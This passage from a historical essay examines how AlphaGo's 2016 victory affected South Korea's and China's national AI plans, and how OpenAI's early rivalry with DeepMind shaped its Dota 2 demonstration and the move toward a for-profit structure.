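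Kim Byung-woon, one of the ETRI researchers, then set out proposals in a journal paper, *Trend Analysis and National Policy for Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued for long-term basic research, support for commercial AI platforms, changes to the law and more training. He submitted the paper on 15 February, after the *Nature* publication but more than three weeks before the first game in Seoul. Because he had also worked on the 2015 study, the paper is not really independent evidence of official interest, but it shows that much of what a national plan might contain had been written down before the match.

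The research institute seems to have been in preparation too. ETNews' *Need for Public and Private Corporation Is Urgent*, a report on meetings held during the match, says that the science ministry intended to support flagship research projects and a private institute opening in the first half of 2016. Both were among the main elements of the plan that followed. It seems unlikely that officials brought several of the country's largest companies together in the few days since the first game, and Gizmodo reported that the institute was already being planned and that AlphaGo's victory sped it up. ETNews also mentioned the influence of the World Economic Forum, which had made the "fourth industrial revolution" the main topic at Davos that January.

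On 14 March, with one game left in the match, the industry ministry also told experts that it would raise yearly research funding for robots, self-driving cars and drones from 13 billion won to 20 billion, and set up a task force on industrial uses of AI. Two months later, the prime minister's committee on information technology added AI to the country's list of strategic industries. Kim Yongjoo reported for ETNews that the committee planned to bring two systems into use by 2018, Exo-Brain for language and Deep View for images. State-backed institutes were already developing both.

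The match's most plausible effects were on the date of the announcement and the political weight behind it. *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?*, by World Bank staff, describes the ministry's strategy as a response to "soaring public attention", and the order of events supports this. Anyone in the ministry who read *Nature* could have known in January that the method worked, but the president announced the plan after the country had watched Lee Sedol lose. In Bostrom's terms, this looks much more like an effect of attention than of a newly revealed idea.

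The match probably made the plan bigger as well, but nobody can say by how much without knowing what the ministry would have asked for if the match hadn't taken place. According to slides by the Software Policy & Research Institute (SPRI), Japan set up a council on AI strategy in April 2016, and the White House published a national research plan in October, although AlphaGo had not beaten a champion from either country. South Korea might well have produced a strategy that year without the match too, but the comparison is rough because Japanese and American officials had also heard about AlphaGo.

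If spending had grown by about 5% a year, as projected, South Korea would not have reached the plan's average of 216 billion won a year until about 2025. That almost certainly exaggerates the acceleration, because public interest in AI was growing everywhere. For 2020, the next government budgeted 1.7 trillion won for data, networks and AI together, 50% more than the year before. But the president's speech in the South Korean government's *Korea National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2019* (2019) still invoked AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol, so even this later increase doesn't reliably show what would have happened without the match.

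### Objections from Korean researchers

Critics mostly doubted that the government would spend the money well, though few thought South Korea should ignore AI. A machine-learning professor, who spoke anonymously to *Nature* and was quoted by Gizmodo, regretted that most of it would go to industry rather than universities. The professor said companies might develop useful products with it but were "basically not interested in the research itself". Lee Min-hwa, a professor at the technical university KAIST, had told ETNews before the announcement that open-source challenge projects would do more than large state-led programmes, and that looser rules on big data and cloud computing were urgently needed.

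The plan for the institute partly answers the first complaint. The ministry said companies would set it up and the government would then pay for "core R&D projects". That suggests the government would fund the research and companies would fund the organisation, but it gives universities no obvious role. The existing budget favoured research far from the market. Of the 89.7 billion won that went directly to research projects in 2016, 88% paid for basic research or for developing fundamental technologies. The experts Lee Dong-wook surveyed wanted more long-term funding for such research and more support for researchers with doctorates, and they advised against crash courses.

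By the following year, some academics were unimpressed. Park Dae-keun, an economist at Hanyang University, told the South China Morning Post's *Now it's personal* that investing in AI had become a popular government catchphrase since the match, after officials had paid it little attention for years. He thought the effort was a little late, because the number of software engineers had been falling for more than a decade and had only recently begun to recover. Kim Yeoung-hwan, a professor of computing at KAIST, saw little change in the technology but said the government, businesses and the media had at least begun to see why AI mattered.

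### The institute and the money after 2016

The institute opened in October 2016, according to SPRI, several months later than the ministry had planned in March. AlphaGo may have sped up the announcement but not the opening. The government published a broader plan for an "intelligent information society" on 27 December, after parliament had impeached Park, who had made AI policy a priority, over a corruption scandal.

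The institute itself is much less well documented. BounceWatch's *인공지능연구원 (AIRI)*, an undated entry in a database of start-ups, describes a Korean company called the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, founded in 2016, with 14 employees and products for finance and animated characters. The institute may have become this company, but the entry doesn't mention the government's plan. If it is the same organisation, it fell far short of becoming the centre of the country's research.

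Meanwhile, large companies were building their own AI teams. The South China Morning Post reported that in 2017 LG Electronics opened an AI laboratory, Naver courted AI specialists in Silicon Valley, and the messaging company Kakao joined with Hyundai to develop AI. These teams came closest to being new South Korean competitors for DeepMind after the match, though the timing alone doesn't show that AlphaGo was the reason for them. At the end of 2020, Jo and Bu's *One Day, Artificial Intelligence Approached... AI Innovation Trapped in Talent Shortage* still described a lack of skilled people as what was holding back Korean AI.

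Official estimates of South Korea's position are evidence against a large effect on the international race. ETNews reported that in 2016 a government technology agency put the country 2.6 years behind the leading countries in AI. In February 2025, responding to new models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the presidential AI committee conceded in its *Plan to Strengthen National AI Capability by Expanding AI Computing Infrastructure* that Korean models were still more than a year behind American ones. The two estimates measure different things, so they don't show that the gap halved, but they do show that South Korea was still behind nine years after the match.

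Judgements made around the match's tenth anniversary were warmer, many of them from people with a stake in the story. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, returned to Seoul in April 2026 and met Lee Sedol again at a Google event. Google DeepMind (2026) presented a new research partnership with the South Korean government as "building on the AlphaGo legacy". Hassabis also met the heads of Samsung, SK, Hyundai and LG, whereas in 2016 he had left after the match without any other public engagements, according to Financial News (2026). A column in Asia Economy was less flattering, describing South Korea as a late entrant to the competition, but one that now had a second golden opportunity. Nobody appears to have measured what the 2016 funding achieved.

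In June 2025 the science ministry proposed investing about 16 trillion won in AI over five years, according to Asia Economy's *"AI Highway" to Be Built Nationwide*. That is about sixteen times the 2016 plan, which also covered five years. The 2027 budget alone includes 9.4 trillion won for AI, as Kim Dong-won (2026) reported for ZDNet Korea in December. Companies and academics now want the government to buy Korean AI systems as well as fund their development.

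## AlphaGo and China's 2017 national AI plan

South Korea's government announced its plan two days after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, but China's best-known response took sixteen months. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, released a *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Writers on AI policy have since called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", the shock that made its leaders take AI seriously. They base this claim on very few sources, and some of the policy behind the plan predated the match.

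### Where the Sputnik claim came from

The New York Times linked the plan to AlphaGo in its report. According to Quartz, the newspaper had spoken to two unnamed professors who had advised China on AI, and they said the defeats at Go had played a role in the State Council's ambitions. Their account carries some weight because people who advise a government hear what its officials talk about. But because the professors are unnamed, readers can't ask them which officials they meant or what those officials would have done if AlphaGo had lost.

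Other writers drew stronger claims from the same report. About two weeks later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published an article saying the games had "galvanized" China's politicians to invest and crediting the two professors with helping to shape the plan (CNAS, 2017). Robohub, a robotics news site, referred to "many" professors instead of two and said the Go defeats caused the State Council to launch the plan. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, an early and detailed study from Oxford, wrote that AlphaGo's success had prompted officials to reconsider their AI strategy immediately. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, repeats the claim that AlphaGo helped drive Chinese investment, citing only the 2017 newspaper report.

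The other main source is Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google's Chinese business who runs a venture-capital fund in Beijing. In the book *AI Superpowers* (2018), he wrote that more than 280 million Chinese viewers watched the five games against Lee Sedol, and that China plunged into an "artificial intelligence fever" overnight. That would be about one person in five, but even if the figure is right, it measures public attention and is weak evidence of what the State Council was thinking. Kai-Fu Lee was also writing mostly about entrepreneurs, investors and students, whom he knew well. He is a good witness to their mood, although he had money invested in the boom he was describing. He conceded that the excitement didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik.

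The professors were talking about politicians and Kai-Fu Lee mainly about the technology industry, but later accounts usually combine the two claims. Accounts also differ on which match caused the shock. Kai-Fu Lee dated the fever to March 2016, but the Asia Society's introduction to an excerpt from his book attributes it to AlphaGo's match against Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, in May 2017. Newsweek (2019) also attributed it to Ke's defeat, and the think tank's article cited both matches. Ding, who is generally careful, dated the Ke Jie match to May 2016, a year too early.

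Ke lost the third and last game on 27 May 2017, as Wu Cheng-yueh (2026) recounts in a retrospective for a Taiwanese news outlet, and the State Council had completed its plan by 8 July. Six weeks is very little time to write a national strategy that covers everything from quantum computing to care for the elderly, and the government had already made AI one of its largest research priorities that February. Ke's defeat might have affected the plan's wording or publicity, but if AlphaGo was a reason for having a plan at all, it must have been because of the earlier match in Seoul.

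### What the State Council set out

DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four specialists in Chinese technology policy, gives the targets in three steps.

| By | Intended position | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion |
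| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion |

A trillion yuan was then about $150 billion. Ding compared the first target with a market-research estimate that China's AI industry would produce about 15 billion yuan in 2017. By that estimate, the industry had to grow tenfold in three years to meet the target.

These are targets for industrial output, and the plan has no overall budget. Any estimate of AlphaGo's effect has to rely on the plan's contents and the order of events, because there is no sum like South Korea's trillion won to compare with earlier spending.

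The plan never mentions Go, AlphaGo or any other foreign demonstration, but it does refer to foreign competition. The State Council wrote that the major developed countries were treating AI as a strategy for competitiveness and national security, and admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The omission of Go is only weak evidence against the Sputnik claim, because a cabinet would be unlikely to cite a board game to explain its national strategy, especially when its country's champion had just lost at it.

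The plan's choice of research topics is more informative. AlphaGo practised against itself, using a form of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. If AlphaGo had shaped the research programme, we might expect this method to be prominent. But it seems to appear once in the list of basic theories, as one of nine topics under one of eight headings, where the English translation calls it "deep intensive learning".

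The first five headings have a different origin. Pan Yunhe, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, had recommended the same five seven months earlier: big data, "cross-media" intelligence (combining text, images, sound and video), systems that join people and machines, the collective intelligence of crowds or swarms, and autonomous machines. In *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0*, Pan (2016) argued that AI was entering a new stage because of the internet, cheap sensors, the growth of data and demand from cities, hospitals and factories. After reviewing sixty years of setbacks, he concluded that social goals and the "information environment" had always driven AI more than research had.

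Pan wrote that AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol had shocked the media and raised expectations. He also cited AlphaGo, along with DeepMind software that saved electricity in Google's data centres, as an example of turning data into knowledge. But his case for a Chinese programme did not depend on AlphaGo. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Pan became head of the expert committee that the science ministry set up in November 2017 to advise on carrying out the plan.

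### Plans and money before July 2017

Ding argued that the State Council's plan formalised AI work already under way in China and sent an unmistakable signal that the work had national priority. His study opens with a list of myths about Chinese AI, the first of which is that the country's AI planning began with this plan. The dates below come mostly from Ding and from *Innovation ecosystems theory revisited* (2025), which lists China's national AI policies from 2015 to 2018.

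| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2015 | The State Council's "Internet Plus" policy, on using the internet throughout the economy, includes support for AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Three ministries issue a plan for the robot industry |
| May 2016 | Four agencies issue a three-year "Internet Plus" plan for AI |
| July 2016 | The five-year plan for science and technology names 15 "megaprojects", none of them for AI as such |
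| Late 2016 | The five-year plan for emerging industries lists AI sixth among 69 tasks |
| February 2017 | The government adds "Artificial Intelligence 2.0" as the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| July 2017 | The State Council releases the national AI plan |

Most of these steps came after the match in Seoul, so the list alone doesn't rule out a large effect. The three-year AI plan's drafters presented it as a way to carry out the State Council's 2015 policy. The Chinese journal *Science & Technology Review* reported in spring 2016 that AlphaGo had set off a new round of debate about AI, and that the national planning commission and other agencies were pressing ahead with the draft. AlphaGo may have added to their haste, but four agencies are unlikely to have conceived, written and approved the whole plan in the two months after Lee's defeat.

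The 2016 plan called for China's AI technology and industry to keep pace with the rest of the world by 2018, with a market on the order of 100 billion yuan. The first target in the State Council's 2017 plan was to be in step with the most advanced countries by 2020, with a core industry of 150 billion yuan. Market size and industrial output are different measures, but the short-term ambition had hardly changed, and the deadline was two years later. The State Council added the long-term aim of world leadership by 2030, and its plan carried the authority of the cabinet.

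The list of megaprojects suggests that AlphaGo did not cause an immediate change of course. Megaprojects are the largest programmes in Chinese science policy and bring substantial funding. The fifteen that the government chose in July 2016, four months after the match, included brain science and quantum communication but no project for AI as such. The government added the Academy of Engineering's proposal only seven months later. By then officials had more than AlphaGo to react to. In October 2016 the Obama administration published the first of three reports on AI, and Ding notes that some analysts found similarities between these reports and the Chinese plan. Researchers at Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, and at a government institute also wrote that China had followed the United States and Canada in releasing a national AI strategy.

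Chinese companies and local governments were already backing AI before the State Council issued its plan. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) says Chinese technology companies invested heavily in AI well before the government set its targets. According to Ding, more AI companies started up in China between 2014 and 2016, and attracted more investment, than in all earlier years combined, though part of that period falls after the match. Other signs of growth clearly predate it. Tse and Wang reported that Chinese applications for AI patents grew by 186% between 2010 and 2014, and that more than 40% of the world's leading AI papers in 2015 had at least one Chinese author. In February 2017 the planning commission chose the search company Baidu to develop a national laboratory for deep learning, the method of training large neural networks that AlphaGo relied on. The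 city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the national plan came out.

These dates also cast doubt on one of Kai-Fu Lee's arguments. He wrote that venture capitalists had "already responded" to the government's call by 2017, when Chinese start-ups received 48% of the world's venture funding for AI. But the State Council published its plan with little more than five months of that year left. Investors had probably made or begun negotiating many of those deals before the plan came out.

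Laskai, in *Beijing's AI Strategy*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in August 2017, explained the State Council's plan partly as an attempt by the science ministry to win back control over high technology from other ministries and the scientific academies. Creemers, Triolo and colleagues (2017), in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI*, likewise traced the plan to a ministry that was losing influence. Four agencies had shared responsibility for the 2016 plan, but the State Council placed the office in charge of the new one inside the science ministry. Creemers and colleagues, who had also translated the plan, don't mention AlphaGo in their analysis. Creemers called the plan a legacy of central planning, in which leaders identify the country's main problem and then derive a long series of smaller problems for officials to solve.

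Chinese leaders had used science for decades to develop the economy and build up the state, and *Shooting the Suns* (Bequelin, 2026) places the country's approach to AI in that long history. The AI megaproject also had a direct model in the sixteen megaprojects that the State Council launched in 2006, in fields such as chips and nuclear reactors. This history makes some kind of national AI programme look likely with or without AlphaGo. It explains the date less well, because a government that often writes such plans still has to decide when a field deserves one.

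### The match that China did not broadcast

AlphaGo played Ke Jie in Wuzhen, China, on 23, 25 and 27 May 2017. Before the match, Ke wrote that the future belonged to AI. He lost all three games and wept during the last. The Chinese government blocked live coverage, according to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S.* Ding describes a wider ban on reporting and suggests that officials were worried about national pride.

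South Korea's government had made use of the public's excitement, but Chinese officials tried to stop people from watching, which is an odd response to a Sputnik moment. If Ding is right about their motive, the ban still supports part of the Sputnik claim, because it means officials thought that losing a Go match reflected on the country. A government embarrassed in this way might well spend more on AI.

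But the ban may have had more to do with Google than with AI. Google had moved its Chinese search engine out of the mainland in 2010 in a dispute over censorship, and a live broadcast from Wuzhen would have given the company extended publicity. By contrast, the State Council's plan told officials to use traditional and new media to publicize AI's achievements and build support for it.

Whatever its motive, the ban is evidence against accounts in which Ke's defeat roused the Chinese public. The 280 million viewers Kai-Fu Lee cites had watched the earlier match, between a British-built program and a South Korean player.

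### Soldiers, searches and Go programs

The best evidence that AlphaGo affected official thinking comes from the Chinese military. In April 2016, a month after Lee's defeat, a workshop discussed what the match meant for the "intelligentization" of military command and decision-making. The match was in the workshop's title, so the connection doesn't have to be inferred from the timing. Participants included people from the Academy of Military Science and the Central Military Commission, which controls the armed forces. Ding's account of the workshop comes from research by Elsa Kania, an American specialist on the Chinese military and one of the plan's translators.

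A Go match would also naturally interest officers, because Go is a game of strategy with a long history in Chinese thought, and AlphaGo had made better long-range decisions than one of the best players alive. Kania told a US congressional commission that the Chinese military expected AI to change the character of warfare. The workshop's subject comes up again in the 2017 plan, where the State Council called for AI to support command, decision-making and "military deduction" (the translators' term, probably meaning war games).

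Even so, the Chinese military's interest in AI began before AlphaGo. In 2014 the US Defense Department announced its "Third Offset" strategy to preserve America's military lead through new technology. Ding reports that China's armed forces responded by changing their modernisation plans to invest more in AI. So by 2016 the officers at the workshop already had a reason to care about AI, and AlphaGo gave them a striking example to discuss. The workshop is evidence that the military took notice of AlphaGo, but showing that the match changed what it bought would require budgets or procurement records.

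Ding cites a Wuzhen Institute report that found that searches for "artificial intelligence" on Baidu, the main Chinese search engine, reached their highest peak of 2016 just after AlphaGo's victory. Searches spiked sharply again in October, when the White House published its first report on AI. This is roughly what we would expect if AlphaGo had been the biggest of several events that drew the Chinese public's attention to AI that year.

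The clearest case of imitation was in Go. By the end of March 2016, a Chinese team was preparing to challenge AlphaGo. Tencent also built a Go program, Fine Art, which won the UEC Cup, a computer Go tournament in Tokyo, in March 2017. DeepMind's method had been public for more than a year by then, and it is hard to believe that Tencent's engineers would have built such a strong program as soon without AlphaGo.

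The skill has since spread much further. In July 2026 KataGo, a program that anyone can download, won the first game of a match against the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, after giving him a two-stone handicap. The *Yangcheng Evening News* reported that it was running on four gaming graphics cards. But the State Council never valued AI for its ability to play Go. Fine Art is weak evidence that AlphaGo changed the government's priorities, though it does show that AlphaGo could change what a team of engineers at a large company worked on.

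The evidence best fits the view that AlphaGo helped Chinese scientists, executives and officials who already wanted a national AI programme. Baidu's chairman and the head of the speech-recognition company iFlytek were calling for AI to become a national strategy at the annual political meetings in Beijing in March 2016, the same month as the match. A public defeat at a game invented in China would have made it easier to persuade politicians. This would explain why two advisers remembered the match as important even though it had so little influence on the plan's contents.

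On that view, AlphaGo saved the programme's supporters some of the time they would have needed to persuade the leadership. They would soon have had other arguments, above all the American reports of October 2016. Without AlphaGo, the State Council would probably have issued a similar plan no more than a year or two later, and perhaps only a few months later. Nobody has published the internal records that would settle the question. An earlier plan also does not necessarily mean earlier progress. Triolo, Webster and Creemers expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several uses of AI by 2030, but doubted that a government plan would be the deciding factor.

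### Who found the story useful

The Sputnik comparison suited Americans who wanted their own government to spend more. In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, also written in 2017, Allen argued that the United States needed a surge of funding like the one that followed Sputnik. At the time, the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10%. Americans had learned from Sputnik that rocketry was a critical technology and that they were behind in it, and in Allen's view China had learned the same about AI from the match against Lee Sedol. As evidence of the match's effect on Beijing, Allen cited the great attention it received in China and the release of the national strategy about a year later.

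Allen was a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, which had published its own version of the story that August. He began with a warning about China from Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, which also owned DeepMind. Several of the people who spread the Sputnik claim therefore had a use for it, though that doesn't make the warning wrong. Most of them also depended on the same newspaper report, so their agreement adds little evidence beyond what the two professors had told the Times.

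The Sputnik comparison also supports the claim less than its users may have intended. Sputnik sped up an American satellite programme that already existed. If AlphaGo had a similar effect, it sped up a Chinese effort that was already under way, which is close to Ding's view.

After the Chinese company DeepSeek released models in early 2025 that came close to the best American ones, commentators in the United States called it a Sputnik moment for their own country. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (2026) rejected the label as a product of "Cold War mentality". People's Daily Online is a state outlet and had its own reason to prefer an account in which China's technology advances through Chinese effort and not because of a race with America.

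## DeepMind, OpenAI and the Dota 2 demonstration, 2013 to 2017

A lawsuit has made public what OpenAI's founders wrote to each other about their rival DeepMind, while Chinese and South Korean officials' discussions of AlphaGo remain unpublished. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped to found OpenAI in 2015 and brought the lawsuit in 2024, arguing that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. Both sides had reasons to choose the messages that suited them, and some messages have passages blacked out. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking. KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported that a jury sided with OpenAI in May 2026, after the company's lawyers argued that Musk had sued too late.

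In December 2013, DeepMind researchers described a program that learned to play seven Atari video games by trial and error, given only the screen image and the score. Without any adjustment between games, it outperformed earlier programs at six of them and a human expert at three. About five weeks later, news broke that Google was buying DeepMind. The price was reportedly between $400 million and $650 million, according to Digitpatrox's *Google's AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk's head*.

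The Atari results may well have helped persuade Google to buy DeepMind, which had no products and little else to show a buyer. But companies seldom negotiate a purchase of that size in five weeks, so if the results did help, Google probably saw them in private before the paper came out. None of the court exhibits listed in The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026) concerns Google's reasons for buying, so the link remains a reasonable guess.

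The evidence of how the purchase affected other people is much stronger. Musk, who had invested in DeepMind, testified in 2026 that before OpenAI existed, Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI, and "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

### Altman's argument for a rival to Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first. He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", and Musk replied that this was probably worth a conversation.

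In his email, Altman discussed who would build AI but not when. Even if nobody can prevent a technology, another well-funded laboratory may make it arrive sooner. In the 2013 race model, an extra team also usually increases the danger. Altman could have answered that his team would be more careful than Google, and a month later he did write that safety should be a "first-class requirement". He named no particular DeepMind result. His argument relied only on the belief that Google was ahead, which Musk already held.

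OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015. The founders had considered saying that they had $100 million, but Musk suggested announcing a $1 billion commitment because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He told Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract talented people. Musk eventually gave the non-profit less than $45 million and other donors gave it more than $90 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024).

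DeepMind seems to have noticed OpenAI before the public did. On the day of OpenAI's launch, Altman emailed Musk that he had just heard DeepMind would make "massive counteroffers" to everyone who had agreed to join. He proposed immediately raising each person's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Altman was relaying hearsay, and people at DeepMind remember the period differently. Nando de Freitas, a former senior researcher there, dismissed most of what the emails contain about DeepMind as "absolute rubbish" in The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). The emails are good evidence of what OpenAI's founders feared about DeepMind, but much weaker evidence of what it was doing.

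### Openness and urgency in early 2016

OpenAI had promised to share its research widely. On 2 January 2016, Musk received an email objecting to this. OpenAI's lawyers and Musk's at first kept the sender's name hidden, but Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) identifies him as Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis wrote that open-sourcing AI was no panacea and might be very dangerous, and he linked to a blog post making the case. As the head of a competitor, he had an obvious interest in the matter, though that doesn't affect whether the argument was sound.

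Musk forwarded the message to his colleagues, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, answered within the hour. He summarised the blog post as a warning that AI might at some point improve very suddenly, and that a safe system might be harder to build than an unsafe one. In that case, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enormous computing power to build an unsafe system. Sutskever concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes", and Musk replied, "Yup."

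More than two years before OpenAI told the public in its Charter to expect less publication, the founders had privately agreed on it. Sutskever was worried about a late stage, when published details might let a reckless developer finish building advanced AI, rather than about papers in 2016 making rivals hurry. The worry that publishing could help a competitor right away first appears in the correspondence in January 2018. Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to work for Musk at Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI couldn't keep up with Google, it might "be making things worse" by continuing to publish, because Google could copy any advance almost at once and use it on a larger scale.

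On 19 February 2016, Musk told Sutskever and Greg Brockman, who ran OpenAI's engineering, that OpenAI needed to achieve something significant within "6 to 9 months to show that we are for real". It didn't have to be an enormous breakthrough, but it should make "key talent around the world" take notice. In his reply, which OpenAI (2024) published with Musk's message, Sutskever was confident of a "conventionally significant" result in that time because the staff were very good, but he expected one that changed the field to take longer and carry more risk. In both men's messages, the intended audience was other researchers. A demonstration that persuaded some of them to leave Google for OpenAI would be a gain, and neither man asked whether it might also lead Google to work faster.

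In the same message, Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of achieving its main aim would probably pass 10% within two or three years, though perhaps not 50%. Three days later he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and was obviously making major progress.

Nobody mentions AlphaGo in the legible parts of these emails, although DeepMind's *Nature* paper on it had come out 23 days before the first of them and Musk had very likely heard about it. Musk also had other reasons for alarm. In another email from 2016, quoted by Digitpatrox, he described a dinner with Hassabis before OpenAI's founding as "extremely alarming" and compared the two laboratories to teams in the Super Bowl and the Puppy Bowl, a television show in which puppies play with a ball. The "mental stress" message was about pay. Brockman had asked how much OpenAI should offer two researchers, and Musk answered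 that DeepMind would beat OpenAI unless it got the best people. AlphaGo may have increased a fear that Musk had held since at least 2015, but the emails don't show that it did.

Musk's deadline fell between August and November 2016, and OpenAI seems to have missed it. According to The Verge's summary of its tax return for that year, OpenAI listed among its achievements a research team, a test version of a software toolkit, a conference and nearly half a dozen papers. That December, Musk told associates at Neuralink, another of his companies, that he doubted OpenAI could catch up with DeepMind at its current pace. He wrote that making OpenAI a non-profit might have been a mistake, because people there felt less urgency.

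### Training a bot for Dota 2

The result that made people take notice came from Dota 2, a video game in which two five-player teams try to destroy each other's bases. Professionals compete for millions of dollars in prizes. OpenAI began with a much smaller version in which two players control one character each. A player wins by killing the opponent twice or destroying a defensive tower.

Researchers had often used games before because a game has a clear objective and a score that a program can learn from. A witness quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* called the choice "sort of a given". Brockman testified in 2026 that working on Dota had been his idea. The project may therefore not have been an imitation of AlphaGo, although Brockman later grouped the two together.

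OpenAI's bot learned mainly by playing against copies of itself, starting from almost nothing. In an update on 12 June 2017, Sutskever told Musk that he found this method very promising because a program that plays against itself always has an opponent of its own strength, so the challenge grows as the program improves, and because a game with simple rules can produce very complex strategies. He expected the bot to master the one-on-one game within a month. On 12 July he reported that it had beaten OpenAI's best test player, who ranked among the top 30 in North America at one-on-one. People could still beat the bot by playing strangely, but his team was working on that.

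The lesson OpenAI learned from the project about computing power was probably more important than the bot. According to Lopatto and Lawler (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, Brockman testified that the first bot trained on 16 processor cores. Each week the team doubled the number and the bot became twice as good. They kept expecting the improvement to "peter out, but it never did". By the June update, each Dota experiment used more than 1,000 cores, six doublings from 16. Sutskever warned that the full five-player game would require experiments at least ten times larger than that.

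In July he also compared OpenAI's stock of graphics processors (GPUs), the chips most used to train neural networks, with his estimates of its competitors' stocks.

| Laboratory, July 2017 | GPUs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 600 |
| OpenAI's target | 5,000 |
| DeepMind, rented from Google Brain for AlphaGo | 5,000 |
| Facebook's AI laboratory | 15,000–20,000 |
| Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory | About 100,000 |

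Sutskever was guessing at the competitors' figures as an outsider, and he was asking for money. He estimated that reaching the target would cost up to $12 million for equipment and $5–6 million to run it for the next year. Together, that is more than half of the roughly $33 million OpenAI took in during 2017. He also thought somebody could eventually build AGI with less than $10 billion of hardware, far more than OpenAI's donors were giving.

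### From a terminal to the main stage

The next day, 13 July, Brockman met Musk and then texted a summary to Shivon Zilis, who acted as a go-between for Musk and OpenAI. Brockman and Musk had agreed to announce the bot around The International, the annual Dota 2 championship in Seattle. OpenAI had originally planned to announce in advance that the bot had beaten the best one-on-one player, then let people at the tournament play against it at a terminal. Musk suggested that the bot play the best player from the winning team instead, and Brockman preferred this.

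Both plans would have revealed the same capability, so the change mainly affected how many people paid attention. Brockman's summary doesn't mention how competitors might react. A text message is unlikely to cover this, and part of it is blacked out, but the subject is also absent from the other messages from that summer that the litigants have released.

On 11 August, OpenAI's bot played the Ukrainian professional Danil Ishutin, known as Dendi, in front of the tournament's audience. Dendi was a former champion whose team was not in the competition that year. The bot won the first game in about ten minutes, and Dendi gave up during the second. Musk wrote on Twitter that OpenAI was the first to defeat the world's best players in competitive e-sports, and that such games were vastly more complex than chess or Go.

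The comparison with Go was generous to OpenAI. Dota 2 is very complex when ten people play it, but the bot could play only the small version, with restrictions on the characters and items, whereas AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol at the full game of Go. OpenAI acknowledged on its tax return that the bot played a "restricted version" of Dota 2. Within days, ordinary players at the tournament had also found odd tactics that defeated the bot, so the weakness that Sutskever had reported in July remained in some form.

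OpenAI did not open-source the code. According to Lopatto and Lawler, Brockman told the court that this was partly because DeepMind was working on something similar with a different game but "had nothing" yet. The other game was presumably StarCraft II, on which DeepMind had announced research in 2016. OpenAI was clearly withholding technology because of a rival, eight months before its Charter. The motive was to protect a lead, which makes this an example of Bostrom's competitiveness hazard. If OpenAI's leaders had been worried about making DeepMind hurry, they would have had at least as much reason to avoid a public match, which showed DeepMind that its competitor had something working.

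It is unknown whether DeepMind hurried. DeepMind was already working on StarCraft, and the trial produced very little evidence about its view of OpenAI, though it produced plenty about OpenAI's view of DeepMind.

### The "triggering event"

Musk emailed Brockman, Sutskever and Altman at 9.17 on the evening of the match. He wrote, "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event," and asked whether they could meet or talk the following afternoon.

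In the legible part of the email, Musk didn't explain what "this" was. When OpenAI published the message in 2024, it placed it directly after a sentence about the Dota victory, so that readers would take the match to be the event. That is very probably right, given the date and the hour. OpenAI also had little to gain from inventing the connection, since its legal interest was in proving that Musk had wanted a for-profit company, whatever had prompted him. But the published accounts of the trial don't include testimony that confirms it. Lopatto and Lawler describe Brockman's evidence on Dota and on the negotiations that followed without connecting either to Musk's phrase. The Verge's summary of an exhibit about the August meeting mentions the "next step" but not the game.

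The next step was to turn OpenAI into a business or attach one to it, which the founders had been discussing for weeks. Musk had expressed doubts about the non-profit structure in his December 2016 email. According to Brockman's texts, Musk said at the 13 July meeting that a non-profit had been right at first but might no longer be, and Brockman and Sutskever agreed.

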